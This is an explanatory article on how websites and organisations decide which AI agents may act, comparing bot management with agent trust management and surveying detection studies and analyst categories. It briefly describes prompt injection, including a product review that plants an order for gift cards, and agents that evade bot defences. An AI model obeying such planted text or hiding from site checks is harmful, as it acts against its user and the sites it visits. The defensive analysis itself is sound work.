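# Deciding which AI agents may act, and how agent trust differs from bot management

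## Bots, AI agents and the two places where access is decided

A bot is any program that sends requests to a website or online service without a person making each one. Search engines use bots to index pages, shops use them to watch competitors' prices, and thieves use them to test stolen passwords. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes a goal from someone, then chooses and carries out the steps itself. For example, it might compare flights, fill in the booking form and pay. An agent that browses the web is also a bot, but most bots are not agents.

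Bot management means detecting automated traffic, judging whether it is harmful, and blocking, slowing or admitting it. Agent trust management means determining whom an agent acts for, how far to trust it and which actions it may take for that user, then revising those decisions in response to its behavior. The research firm Forrester renamed its market category to reflect this change, and its *Bot Management Graduates* gives the new question as "How much do I trust this bot, AI agent, or human?"

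Bots already make up a very large share of web traffic, but AI agents still account for very little of it. The trade news site PPC Land reported figures from Cloudflare, a company that carries and filters traffic for many websites, showing that automated systems made 57.4% of requests for web pages in the week ending 5 June 2026. About half of that automated traffic came from crawlers collecting text to train AI models. Packer (2026), in *Only 1 in 500 Visitors Is an AI Agent (So Far)*, counted visitors instead of requests, so the results are not directly comparable with Cloudflare's. Of 9.8 million visitors over 30 days, 44% were bots and 0.2% were agents browsing for a person. Packer runs a detection service and can count only the agents it recognises, so agents' true share may be higher. Fortune (2026) cites the security firm HUMAN, which measured a 7,851% rise in one year in traffic from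 agents that click links and fill in forms.

### Users, operators and sites

The user is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. The operator is the company or person that runs the agent, and the site is the website or service that receives its requests. With an ordinary crawler, the user and the operator are the same. Lee, in *The age of agents*, contrasts GPTBot, which fetches and indexes pages for its owner, OpenAI, with an agent that someone has told to book the best round-trip flight to New York. A company still runs the flight agent, but a customer directs it. Cloudflare's public directory of bots has a field for this distinction. In *Bot Information for Google-Agent*, "direct" access means the operator controls the bot, and "intermediary" access means end users can. But Loosemore (2026), in *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for public services and established businesses,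 points out that a scraper might be working for one user and an agent for thousands, and that a site may not be able to tell which from the traffic alone.

People in the field do not agree on exactly what counts as an agent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) does not settle on a definition, but uses four working criteria to select 30 products. Each had to operate with little oversight, pursue high-level goals through planning, change things in the world through tools, and cope with under-specified instructions. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, defines an agent as software that takes actions based on decisions the model makes while it is running. This property matters most for access control, because nobody can list and approve the agent's steps beforehand. Web standards use the word more loosely. *HTTP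 Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), a draft internet standard, applies it to any software that builds and signs web requests, such as a browser or a command-line download tool, even if the software contains no AI model.

Where an agent runs strongly affects what a site can learn about it. A hosted agent runs on its operator's servers. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, for example, works in a virtual computer with its own browser, and Google publishes the network addresses from which its hosted agents visit sites. A local agent runs on the user's device or in the user's browser. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) describes two forms: extensions, such as Claude for Chrome, and whole browsers with a built-in agent, such as ChatGPT Atlas. A local agent's requests come from a home connection and carry an ordinary browser's label, so a site cannot use the connection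 or the label to tell the agent from its user. The agent may also be working in a session where the user is already logged in.

A declared agent tells the site that it is an agent, whether or not the site can verify this. Staufer and colleagues, whose data end in December 2025, found no documentation that 21 of the 30 agents they studied disclose this by default. Seven agents published a stable browser label and IP address range that sites could use to recognise them. Six used labels that looked like Chrome's and home or local IP addresses.

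### Four questions about one pair of shoes

Suppose a customer tells an agent to buy one pair of shoes from a named shop for at most $120 by Friday. Some time later an order reaches the shop's website. The shop could ask four things about it:

1. Is this software, or a person?
2. Whose software is it?
3. For whom does it act?
4. May it do this particular thing?

People often treat an answer to one of these questions as an answer to the others, which causes practical mistakes. For example, a successful login verifies only control of an account, according to *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026), but it is commonly taken as proof that the customer is at the keyboard. A program can use valid credentials as easily as a person can. Similarly, an identity that a site has accepted as an agent's doesn't prove that an agent is using it, since a simple script can use it too. Even knowing that the visitor is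 software helps the shop very little here, because the customer wanted software to place the order.

Authentication checks that a party is who it says it is, which for an agent means establishing whose software it is. To authenticate a person, a site relies on something the person is, has or knows, such as a fingerprint, a phone or a password. *AI Identity* (2026) argues that an agent has none of these, because it has no single body that persists from one session to the next and resists copying. In practice, a site can check a cryptographic key held by the agent's operator. If the check succeeds, a shop knows which company's agent service an order came through. That company may have many customers, and the key does not show which of them the agent is acting for.

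Whom the agent acts for depends on delegation, in which a user gives an agent limited authority to act on their behalf. South treats this as separate from authenticating the agent, because someone must also authenticate the user and record what authority the user meant to give. Many systems skip these steps and log an agent's actions exactly as they would log the user's own. If our customer later denies ordering the shoes, the shop can't tell from such a log whether the customer, the agent or a thief placed the order.

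Authorisation is deciding whether an authenticated party, here the agent, may take a particular action. An order on Thursday for one pair at $115 is within the customer's instruction. An order for two pairs is outside it, and so is one pair at $135, or one pair at $115 on Saturday. The agent, its operator and the customer are the same in all four cases, so checking their identities would not separate the good order from the bad ones. The shop may also set conditions that the order has to satisfy, such as one pair per customer for a limited release.

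Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey of the research, add that permission for one step does not carry over to the next. For example, an agent may be allowed to read a document but not to send it to anyone. Similarly, permission to spend $115 on shoes does not include permission to open a store credit account for a discount. Zhou and Zhang warn against treating a finished task as evidence that the agent stayed within its authority, and here the customer would get the shoes on time and under budget even if the agent had opened the account without permission. They also distinguish a grant, which hands over part of the user's authority under stated conditions, from an approval, an explicit confirmation that permits a sensitive step or widens the grant. The instruction to buy the shoes is a grant, and the customer gives an approval by tapping "yes" on a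 phone when the only pair in the right size costs $128.

### Signatures and tokens

A public-key signature lets a site check the origin of a request without sharing a secret with the sender. The operator creates a matching pair of keys, keeps the private one secret and publishes the public one at a web address. For each request, the agent's software uses the private key to compute a short code, the signature, from chosen parts of the request, such as the name of the site it is addressing. The site fetches the public key and uses it to check that the matching private key produced the signature and that nobody has changed those parts since. Web Bot Auth, the draft standard for signing web requests from bots and agents, works this way. Meunier and Major, who wrote the September 2026 version, say a valid signature proves only that someone holding a key published at that address signed the message.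 It does not establish who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether the request is authorised. A site can recognise the same address on the next visit, but it needs another source to learn which company is responsible for it.

An access token is a short digital credential that states or stands for what its holder may do. Under OAuth, an established standard for issuing tokens, the user signs in at the service that holds the account, sees what the agent is asking for, and agrees. The service then issues a token, which the agent attaches to each later request, so the agent never needs the password. The token can cover much less than the user's own powers, for example reading past orders without changing the delivery address. The service can let it expire after an hour or revoke it sooner. But many tokens work for whoever holds them, like a cinema ticket. *Back to the Future*,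 by two identity specialists at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes tokens left unprotected in configuration files and logs, where anyone who finds one can use it. Short lifetimes reduce the danger, and so do tokens that work only with a key held by the rightful owner. A token is also only as precise as its terms, so one that permits its holder to "place orders" does not specify an amount such as $120 or a day such as Friday.

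### The site's decision and the organisation's decision

In the shoe example, the shop is judging an agent it does not run. From the request, it sees the network address, the browser label, a signature if there is one, the account in use and the contents of the basket. It does not see the customer's instruction unless someone sends it in a form the shop can check, and it cannot see the model or what the agent read on other sites. With a local agent, the shop may not know that an agent is there. NIST's specialists say that businesses dealing with consumers' agents have little or no control over those agents' identities, and may struggle to tell an agent from a human when the user has shared a password with it.

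The shop does control its own side of the transaction. It can refuse the order, cap its value, ask the customer to confirm, or hold the parcel for an hour so that the customer can cancel. Loosemore recommends such limits on any action with serious consequences because they still work when the software provides no evidence about itself. That seems right, though a site that relies on them alone will impose the same extra steps on customers who are doing their own shopping.

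Access is also decided inside an organisation that runs its own agents. For example, a company may let its support agent issue refunds of up to $50 on its own. The agent can refund a customer $38 for a broken lamp, but it has to pass a request for $80 to a member of staff. The company is the user here because the agent acts on its behalf, while the customer is someone the agent deals with. If the company runs the agent itself, it is also the operator.

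Such a company can see and control much more than the shop can. It chooses the agent's tools, issues its tokens, can log its instructions and actions, and can switch it off. It can also put the $50 limit in the payment system, which will reject an $80 refund whatever the agent attempts. That is safer than only writing the limit into the agent's instructions, since a customer's message might contain prompt injection, text planted to make the agent follow someone else's instructions. The company still has to decide what the limit covers, because a limit of $50 per refund would let the agent pay the same customer $50 ten times in an afternoon.

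But the company can't see everything about its agent. Many companies build agents on another firm's platform, and Staufer and colleagues describe the result, in the case of the business software firm HubSpot, as a joint product that neither side fully sees or controls, because the platform provider cannot foresee every use and the business cannot inspect the model. The company also has less control when its agent deals with outsiders. South finds that existing standards work well when an agent uses several tools inside one organisation, where a single system manages identities and permissions, but begin to fail when the agent works with another organisation that does not share that system.

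Official guidance has started with the easier of the two settings. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) proposed a NIST project on agents within enterprises, where "greater control and visibility can be maintained". They left external agents from untrusted sources for possible later work. By late 2026 the project had published a summary of the comments it received and was taking further feedback on a rolling basis, according to its page at NIST's cybersecurity centre (NCCoE), *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. The page now uses "SI", for super intelligence, in place of "AI".

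Both decisions can apply to the same agent. If the company with the refund agent also sends a purchasing agent to buy replacement lamps from a supplier's website, the company decides how much that agent may spend, and the supplier decides whether to accept the order. The supplier cannot see the spending limit, which is stored in the company's own systems.

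## How bot management works and where AI agents break its assumptions

Shops used bot management to keep out abusive automation long before they had to judge other people's purchasing agents. In credential stuffing, an attacker's program takes over accounts by trying stolen usernames and passwords on a login page until some of them work. Hoarding bots grab limited stock, such as concert tickets or a new shoe, for resale. Scrapers copy prices, articles or whole databases, and other bots open fake accounts in bulk to collect sign-up offers or send spam. In all of these attacks, a program does thousands of times what a customer would do once. A site could therefore reasonably treat any program as an attacker, with exceptions for search engines and a few other useful bots.

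Akamai, which sells bot management, still describes two groups of bots. "Good" or "verified" bots identify themselves, while the site has to detect "bad" or "unverified" ones. Akamai concedes that some legitimate agents may fall into the second group because they have no proper way to authenticate themselves.

### How a site scores a visit

The first evidence about a visitor is its IP address. Reputation services record which addresses belong to data centres and which have sent abuse before, which catches cheap bots on rented servers. But an address identifies a network, and everyone on that network shares its reputation, so a person on a company VPN can have a bad reputation and a bot can have a good one. Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) tested common defences on nine test websites in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*. Cloudflare's free Bot Fight Mode admitted even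 cURL, a command-line download tool that identifies itself in every request, probably because the researchers were connecting from a university. Among hosted agents, ChatGPT Agent mostly used recognisable data-centre addresses, while Browser Use and Skyvern each used more than 30 networks, and the study's reputation service recognised only 1% or 2% of their addresses as data-centre ones.

Each request also carries the browser label mentioned earlier, the User-Agent header, a line of text that lists the browser and operating system. The sender can write anything there, so a filter on this header catches only software that is identified accurately in it. In the same tests, such a filter stopped one tool, the scraping program scrapy. A false label can still help the site detect a bot if other information contradicts it. For example, the crawling tool Crawl4AI put an outdated browser version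 in the header while its browser gave the true version to scripts on the page.

Fingerprints supply much of that contradicting evidence. When software opens an encrypted connection, it lists the encryption methods it supports. This list differs from one program to another and is called a TLS fingerprint, after the protocol that encrypts web traffic. Once the page has loaded, a script can read the screen size, fonts, number of processor cores and similar details, which together make up a browser fingerprint. These techniques expose simple programs that pose as browsers and hosted agents that run on unusual machines. ChatGPT Agent, for example, reported 13 processor cores and a 1280 × 960 screen. Fingerprints are much less useful when visitors have the same setup. Wang and colleagues found that ChatGPT Atlas, Browser Use and Claude for Chrome produced identical browser fingerprints on the same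 Mac. People who use privacy tools to hide such details may look suspicious because their fingerprints are unusual.

Behavioural signals come from how the visitor types, scrolls and moves the mouse. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the agents' pointers jumped straight to whatever they clicked, whereas people's pointers traced a continuous path. Some agents pasted text or filled in fields without any keystrokes, and Browser Use typed with about 5 milliseconds between keys. But password managers also fill in fields without keystrokes, and some people with disabilities never use a mouse. Behaviour also takes time to observe. The researchers' behavioural classifier needed about three minutes to reach its best accuracy, and most agents had finished the task by then. Adding the browser fingerprint cut the time to about one minute.

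Rate limits cap the number of requests one address or account can make in a given period. They work without identifying the visitor, which makes them useful against scraping and password guessing. A low cap will also cut off an office where hundreds of people share an address, while a scraper that spreads its requests over many addresses stays under it. A popular hosted agent could be cut off in the same way as the office, since its operator may send thousands of customers' requests from a small range of addresses.

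If the evidence is unclear, the site may show a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for programs. Some people fail it and some programs pass.

Lists of verified bots, by contrast, let known automation in. According to Lee, Cloudflare vets bots that are open about who they are and what they do. A site can recognise a listed bot by its User-Agent header and expected addresses, or more recently by signed requests. Akamai describes identifying good bots as "guesswork" that takes a lot of maintenance, and recommends checking at least two factors because impostors can copy one. Such lists suit search crawlers, which have few operators and one purpose each, but they leave out new and small operators.

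The system then combines its evidence into a score, and the site chooses whether to admit the visitor, present a challenge or block. Google's reCAPTCHA v3 gives each visit a score from 0 to 1, where higher is better and the default pass mark is 0.5. Scoring is now the usual method. In *Broken Gates*, Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues (2026) looked for four major services on the landing pages of about 350,000 popular sites and found at least one on 35,786 of them. reCAPTCHA v3 accounted for 67% of those deployments. The number of protected sites is certainly higher, because many put these checks only on login or checkout pages.

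An accurate bot score does not show whether automated traffic is harmful. Cloudflare runs a hosted browser service that signs its requests, and Lee reports that the service always receives a bot score of 1, which marks traffic as almost certainly automated. The score is correct, but a site that blocks every low score will also block the service's legitimate users.

### How well agents solve CAPTCHAs

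In 2025, CAPTCHAs still separated people from agents fairly well. *Open CaptchaWorld* (2025) tested both on 20 types of modern puzzle, excluding distorted text and simple image recognition because ordinary software could already solve them. People succeeded 93.3% of the time, compared with 40.0% for the best agent, which used OpenAI's o3 model.

The gap had narrowed a lot by the following year. *CaptchaArena* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reused the 20 puzzle types in a new set of 4,000 puzzles, which people and models attempted through the same interface. Two people averaged 94.1%. Three commercial models scored between 49% and 69%, and a small open model trained for the task scored 71.7%. The puzzles and the interface differed from those used in 2025, so the two gaps are only roughly comparable.

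If 94% of people and 69% of agents answer correctly, a correct answer is weak evidence that a visitor is human, raising the odds by only about a third. A wrong answer is stronger evidence that the visitor is an agent, since agents fail about five times as often as people. But on a page where 90% of visitors are people, most of those who fail on a single attempt would still be people.

Sites can make the test harder. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) measured how this affects eight models on ten types of puzzle. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, solved 90% of puzzles on clean pages and 79% on pages with distracting content around the puzzle. On harder versions of five of the puzzle types, it solved 62%. The researchers then required the clicks and drags to be consistent with solving the puzzle. On the eight types that allowed this check, Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 88% to 24%, and Gemini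 3.1 Pro scored highest at 45%.

Checking the process looks promising, but the main results include no human score, so they don't show how many people would fail the stricter test. All three studies also used models older than the strongest ones available in late 2026, so current agents may do better. Even a CAPTCHA that no agent could solve would be of limited use to a shop that wants customers' agents to buy things, because it would block those agents along with the hoarding bots.

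### How well sites can detect agents

Three independent studies from 2026 found that agents leave enough traces to distinguish them from people, at least in a laboratory. However, deployed defences often still let agents in.

Fayolle and colleagues sent six agents to their test sites, along with simple scrapers, scripted browsers and human visitors, and analysed 1,383 visits from January and February 2026. OpenClaw, and Claude for Chrome when it used Sonnet 4.5, got past every defence, including two combinations of several defences. The researchers also trained a classifier to identify each visitor as a particular tool or a person. It was right 99.3% of the time with all the technical evidence, 93.1% with browser fingerprints alone, 59.6% with IP information alone and 45.4% with TLS fingerprints alone. Hosted agents were easier to spot than local ones. Some agents' "stealth" settings made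 them more conspicuous, because the altered details no longer matched one another. The 99.3% figure probably overstates the classifier's accuracy, because all the human visits came from two of the researchers' own Linux computers.

Wang and colleagues used a broader human sample. They ran seven agents 1,000 times each on made-up flight-booking, shopping and forum pages, and compared them with 56 students who did the same tasks on their own computers. They report F1, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms and equals 1 for a perfect classifier. A classifier using only browser fingerprints scored 0.82, and one using only behaviour scored 0.999. But on tasks missing from its training data, the behavioural classifier's score fell as low as 0.63. Combining both kinds of evidence kept F1 above 0.93. A behavioural detector trained only on other kinds of page may therefore be unreliable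 on a shop's site.

The same researchers turned on Cloudflare's free controls for blocking AI bots and tested all seven agents. Only Manus was unable to complete the tasks. Manus identifies itself and appears in Cloudflare's public directory, so the block probably relied on its own declaration. The other six agents did not declare themselves and got through, which gives operators a reason not to identify their agents. Cloudflare's paid products may do better, but the study did not test them.

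Results were similar with newer models. In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) ran six agents 30 times each and compared them with 30 people and three conventional crawlers. Behaviour over a full visit was enough to identify every agent and every person. Network evidence was much weaker. Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT made such similar connections that the classifier never correctly identified Gemini from its TLS fingerprint or its request headers. With all the evidence combined, the average F1 after three requests was only a little over 0.6, and a site that has to decide on the first page would get roughly that performance. The researchers did not test whether their classifier still worked on later versions of the agents.

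There is much less evidence about agents on real sites. Fayolle and colleagues also recorded uninvited traffic to their test sites for four months and found none that clearly matched the agents they had studied. This may be weak evidence about shops or airlines, because the test sites had randomised addresses and offered nothing a customer would send an agent to buy.

### A hypothetical million sessions

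In an invented example, a shop receives 1,000,000 sessions in a month, of which 930,000 come from people, 60,000 from abusive automation and 10,000 from customers' agents. The agents' 1% share is five times what Packer counted in 2026. The shop's detector flags 98% of all automated sessions and wrongly flags 0.5% of human ones, and the shop blocks every flagged session.

| Who or what is behind the session | Sessions | Share flagged | Blocked |
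|---|---:|---:|---:|
| People | 930,000 | 0.5% | 4,650 |
| Abusive automation | 60,000 | 98% | 58,800 |
| Customers' agents | 10,000 | 98% | 9,800 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | | 73,250 |

Most security teams would be pleased with this detector, yet 14,450 of the 73,250 sessions it blocks, or about 20%, are legitimate (4,650 people and 9,800 customers' agents).

A better detector would still block customers' agents, because the shop blocks sessions for being automated when it wants to know whether they are harmful. Flagging 99.9% of automation instead of 98% would stop another 1,140 abusive sessions, but it would also block another 190 sessions by customers' agents. Even a perfect detector, which flags all automation and no people, would block 70,000 sessions, of which 10,000, or one in seven, are legitimate.

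Recognising agents would help more. If the shop could identify half of its customers' agents and exempt them without letting in any abuse, the original detector would block 9,550 legitimate sessions, fewer than the perfect detector would. The benefit grows with the number of agents. With 50,000 customers' agents and 40,000 fewer human sessions, the original detector would block 112,250 sessions, and 53,450 of them, nearly half, would be legitimate.

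The example also depends heavily on the 0.5% error rate for people. None of the three detection studies measured that rate on a working site, and their samples are too small to establish it. Kang and colleagues' classifier made no mistakes on 30 people, but with a sample that small, the true error rate could still be almost 10%. At that rate, the shop would block around 88,000 human sessions.

### Familiar browsers and changes of course

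An agent is hardest to detect when it works inside the customer's own browser. Suppose a customer logs in to a grocery site, solves the CAPTCHA and then tells the browser's agent to repeat last week's order. The IP address, device and account history are all the customer's. Only the typing and mouse movements have changed, and many sites do not record them. Ousat and colleagues found that score-based checks responded largely to whether the browser and account looked trustworthy, regardless of who or what was using them.

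A hosted agent can cause the opposite mistake. If the customer gives it a password, it logs in from an unfamiliar machine, possibly in another country, and goes straight to the checkout. To a system that checks for account takeover, this resembles a thief using a stolen password. The site could ask the customer to confirm the login, but if it blocks the session instead, the customer's legitimate purchase fails.

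Bot management also tends to assume that a visitor's intent stays the same throughout a visit. This is true of a scraper, so checking it on arrival is usually enough. But an AI agent's intent can change because of something it reads. For instance, a product review might contain a prompt injection that tells the agent to add ten gift cards to the basket. The agent's address, fingerprint and signature would stay the same, so the site could detect the change only from what the agent then tried to do.

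Akamai gives the example of someone tricking an agent into buying several products during a sale while logging in under various accounts. This is ordinary scalping, but through an agent that the site has already identified and decided to trust. Blocking the agent service would stop it but would also shut out the service's other customers. To stop only the person responsible, the site has to know which user is behind each request, which Akamai says will need new protocols. Akamai has a commercial interest in that conclusion because it sells products that would check the new credentials, but sites do have difficulty identifying the user behind an agent.

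### What bot management still does well

The older attacks continue, and the older tools still work against much of the software behind them. Kang and colleagues identified all three conventional crawlers almost perfectly from network evidence alone. In Fayolle and colleagues' tests, Cloudflare's Turnstile check, Anubis (a program that makes each visitor's browser do a small calculation) and both CAPTCHA products all stopped the simple scrapers. Scripted browsers got past some of these defences, but not Turnstile or the visible CAPTCHA.

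Simple automation can do serious damage through volume alone. *Protecting Small Organizations from AI Bots with Logrip* (2025) describes the Community Science Institute, a small organisation that publishes water-quality data for New York State. Using 20 days of server logs, the study estimated that AI crawlers and other bots produced roughly 80–95% of the traffic, based on patterns such as unnaturally regular visits. The institute was happy to share its data, but the crawlers were slowing the site down for people. It did not need to know whom each crawler worked for, because slowing or blocking the heaviest traffic would solve the problem.

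Publishers that block declared AI bots still need to detect undeclared ones. At a group of publishers, Akamai found that scrapers it had to detect sent eight times as much traffic as AI bots did. Akamai profits from concern about hidden scrapers and chose the publishers itself, so the ratio may not hold elsewhere. It attributes part of the gap to the publishers' strict instructions to AI bots, which most declared AI bots obey.

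## How analysts define bot and agent trust management

Companies choosing security software often consult analyst firms, which study a market, interview vendors and their customers, and sell reports and advice. When a large firm such as Forrester or Gartner defines a category, buyers can use its report as a shortlist and its scoring criteria as a list of requirements. This encourages vendors to build the features the firm scores.

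A category can also affect which department pays. Sandy Carielli, the Forrester analyst who covers bots, finds that security teams still hold the budget in many organisations, but she increasingly hears from leaders in technology, e-commerce, marketing and fraud prevention. This comes from *Key Takeaways From Our Conversation With Forrester*, an account of her discussion with the head of DataDome. DataDome published the account and sells this software.

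### From "bot or not?" to degrees of trust

According to Forrester, bot management software in 2019 classified traffic as "bot or not", and later as "good bot, bad bot, or human". The two stages overlapped. In Forrester's *Retailers, Don’t Let Grinchy Bots Ruin Your Holiday Season* (2019), an analyst already advised retailers to admit Google's crawler because it helps customers find them.

By 2025, some automated traffic came from people who had asked ChatGPT or a similar service to do something for them. A site that blocked this traffic could lose business. Carielli gives the example of a company whose agent read suppliers' prices and ordered accordingly. One supplier blocked the agent and received no more orders from it. In October 2025 Forrester renamed the category "bot and agent trust management". The question is now how much to trust each visitor, which allows for responses between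 admitting and blocking. A shop might let one agent check out and another only browse.

### Forrester's definition, phrase by phrase

In Forrester's definition, the software first "identifies and analyzes the intent of automated traffic" to a company's application, such as its website. The definition covers a shop judging its customers' agents, but not a company controlling its own refund agent. It also leaves out people, although Forrester's question about trust includes them.

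Intent is what the visitor, or whoever sent it, is trying to achieve. Software can only infer this from behaviour. For example, a competitor's scraper and a customer's agent waiting for a pair of shoes to fall to $120 might both check the price every ten minutes, using identical requests. The detection studies in the previous section measured how well a site can tell agents from people, so their accuracy figures don't show how well it can tell honest agents from harmful ones.

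The software should then form "ongoing trust relationships with good bots and agents". But people who agree about a bot's intent can still disagree about whether it is good for the site. Forrester's *Secure The Future Of Internet Traffic As Agents Take Over* describes colleagues who disagree about whether to admit AI companies' scrapers. Some worry about copied content and server costs, while others want the scrapers to read the site so that their brand appears in AI answers.

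"Ongoing" means the site keeps reassessing an agent after admitting it. Carielli uses the term "intent hijacking" for when a trusted agent's behaviour changes, either because someone tampered with it or because it drifted on its own. A site that relied on an approved list would keep admitting such an agent until someone removed it from the list.

Forrester also expects the software to respond to malicious bots and agents by "rejecting and misdirecting" them. Rejecting a bot means blocking it. Misdirecting it means sending a false or useless response, such as a made-up price, so that its owner does not realise the site has detected it. Misdirection is riskier than blocking if the software mistakes a customer's agent for a malicious one. A customer whose agent is blocked can still visit the shop in person, but one whose agent receives a false "out of stock" notice will probably buy elsewhere.

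The last aim is "increasing attacker costs". Suppose a reseller's bot makes 1,000 attempts to buy a limited shoe and gets 20 pairs, which the reseller sells for a gain of $40 each, or $800. At 10 cents an attempt, the reseller makes $700 after costs. If the shop's defences raise the cost to $1 an attempt, the reseller loses $200. A customer's agent that makes a single attempt would cost its user only 90 cents more, so raising the cost per attempt can deter bulk abuse even when the shop can't tell the bot from the agent.

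### What the 2026 Wave evaluated

Forrester published a Landscape, which surveys the vendors in the new category, and a Wave, which scores a smaller group of them. The Landscape of December 2025 covered 19 vendors, according to HUMAN Security's *HUMAN Included in Forrester’s Bot And Agent Trust Management Software Landscape* (2025). The Wave for the second quarter of 2026 scored eight.

Spotlight's *The Forrester Wave*, a summary of the report, lists the conditions for inclusion. A vendor needed at least $10 million a year in revenue from this software and had to sell it mainly as a standalone product. The vendor also had to come up often in Forrester's conversations with clients, and other vendors had to regard it as a competitor. These conditions favour established companies, so a buyer who relies on the Wave could miss a small firm with a better way of recognising agents.

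Carielli scored the products separately on several uses, including protecting accounts, managing trust in AI agents and securing transactions. Carielli also made "intent visibility", or how well a product shows what visitors are trying to do, a separate criterion. The top group, which Forrester calls Leaders, consisted of DataDome, HUMAN and Kasada.

Forrester told buyers to involve security, fraud, e-commerce and marketing staff in setting the rules. It said to judge products not only on detection but also on whether they explain their decisions and show which customer an agent belongs to. Forrester also valued vendors' support, noting that a few let customers warn them of upcoming sales likely to attract bots.

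Forrester's Sandy Carielli interviewed 22 companies for the Wave, and 13 said they were already investigating AI agent trust. That may overstate interest in the wider market because, as she explained in *It's An Agent's World* in September 2026, each vendor in the Wave puts forward customers for these interviews. Companies investigating agent trust may also never adopt it.

Many readers will learn about the Wave only from the vendors it ranks. Forrester's reports are available to paying clients or sold individually, and a related one on AI agent and bot traffic costs $1,495. The Leaders advertise their best results for free. DataDome reports the highest score for its current product, Kasada's *Forrester Wave LEader Q2 2026 Bot and Agent Trust Management* reports one of the highest scores for strategy, and HUMAN Security's *HUMAN named a LEADER in The Forrester Wave* reports the only full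 marks for threat intelligence. These claims can all be true, but buyers can't learn from them where a product scored badly.

### Retailers that block shoppers' agents

In October 2026, Forrester's Emily Pfeiffer argued in *Don't Block All The Bots* that retailers need protection from unwanted bots, but blocking every agent can also block shoppers. Amazon had recently stopped Meta's Muse agent from making purchases on its marketplace. Pfeiffer's colleague Sucharita Kodali wrote that Amazon appeared to want direct control of the customer relationship and the checkout. If so, better information about Muse's intent would not have changed Amazon's decision. In November, Marketplace's *AI agents are here to help with your online shopping* (2026) reported that some retailers accepted shopping agents and others, including Amazon, blocked them.

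Admitting agents can also annoy customers. Forrester's *As Consumers Turn To Agentic AI Use Cases, Businesses Must Adapt* warns that people may go elsewhere if agents always get ahead of them in the queue. But always slowing or blocking agents would frustrate the people who sent them. In the US, 53% of Generation Z consumers were interested in using agents for travel, concerts and similar experiences.

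Actual use is much lower, at least for browsers with built-in AI. In a July 2026 survey of Forrester's online research community, 8% of respondents used them often and 61% never did. Since Packer counted only 0.2% of visitors as agents, blocking them probably costs most retailers little today. Forrester's warning matters more for retailers whose customers adopt agents early, and for suppliers whose business customers automate their ordering.

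### How Gartner divides the same ground

Gartner's terms mostly concern an organisation's own agents. In a poll of 125 attendees at a May 2025 webinar, 52% used or planned to use agents mainly for internal administration, compared with 23% for work with customers (Gartner, 2025).

Gartner treats control of AI agents as part of identity and access management (IAM), the practice of giving people and programs identities and deciding what each may reach. "Machine IAM" is the part that covers software and devices, and the programme for Gartner's December 2026 conference, *All 2026 Conference Sessions*, also uses the terms "AI agent identity" and "IAM for AI agents". Gartner (2026) argues that older IAM systems suit human users with fixed roles, while agents need permissions that depend on delegation and context. It predicts that 25% of breaches will come through agents by 2028 because of weak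 machine identities and rules that ignore context, but does not explain in its announcement how it reached that figure.

In a separate announcement, Gartner (2026) sorts agents into four levels of autonomy, each with more controls than the last. For customer refunds, an "observe" agent could look up an order, and an "advise" agent could draft a reply for staff to send. An "act with approval" agent could issue a refund only after a person confirmed it. An "act autonomously" agent could issue refunds within set limits while staff reviewed exceptions and overall results.

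The refund agent described earlier issues refunds of up to $50 on its own and passes larger ones to staff, so it doesn't fit neatly into one level. A company with such an agent would do better to assign a level to each action than to the whole agent.

Gartner calls software that supervises other agents "guardian agents" and describes three roles for it. Reviewers check what an AI system produces, monitors track its actions for someone to follow up, and protectors adjust or block its actions as it works. With the refund agent, a reviewer could catch a false promise in a message to a customer, a monitor could report ten $50 refunds to the same person, and a protector could stop the eleventh. Unlike a fixed limit in the payment system, a guardian built on an AI model may be vulnerable to prompt injection if it reads the same messages as the agent.

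Gartner published its first Market Guide for guardian agents in February 2026. A Market Guide describes an early, unsettled market and does not rate its vendors (The Hacker News, 2026).

### Non-human identity and Know Your Agent

"Non-human identity" is the security industry's term for anything other than a person that has access to an organisation's systems. IDC (2025), another analyst firm, includes devices, cloud programs, bots, AI agents and service accounts, which are accounts that software uses to log in.

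One Identity's *Gartner Research to Cut Through Machine Identity and AI Agent Market Hype*, a vendor's summary of a June 2026 Gartner report, criticises the term for lumping together identities, accounts and credentials. For the refund agent, the identity records which agent it is, the account holds its permissions in the payment system, and the token is the credential it uses to get in. Revoking a stolen token would stop the thief from using it, but would not correct an account with too many permissions. One Identity offers the Gartner report free to people who sign up for its marketing emails, and tells them that its own products help cover every layer.

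"Know Your Agent" echoes "know your customer", the identity checks that banks make. In commerce, it usually means verifying an agent before doing business with it. Kartik Venkatesh (2026), in a TechRadar opinion piece also called *Know your agent*, presents it alongside identity verification as essential for secure AI commerce. In Loosemore's broader use of the term, a service checks who sent the agent and what the user allowed, then applies its own limits, including to agents that don't identify themselves. It also issues a receipt that the user can use to challenge the action. Loosemore stresses that Know Your Agent is neither a detector nor a single product.

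| Category | Question it answers | Who buys it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bot management | Is this visitor a harmful bot? | Security teams | Whom an agent acts for |
| Bot and agent trust management | How far should our site trust this visitor, and for which actions? | Security, fraud, e-commerce and marketing teams | The company's own agents |
| Web application protection platform | Is this traffic an attack on our site? | Security teams | Usually, trust in customers' agents |
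| Machine IAM, or non-human identity management | Which programs and agents have access to our systems, and what may each reach? | Identity and security teams | Whether a permitted action is sensible |
| Guardian agents | Is our agent doing what we intended? | Technology, security and AI leaders | Other people's agents visiting our site |
| Know Your Agent | Who sent this agent, and what did its user allow? | Shops and public services, though it is not a single product | In its narrow sense, agents that do not identify themselves |

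### A separate market or a feature

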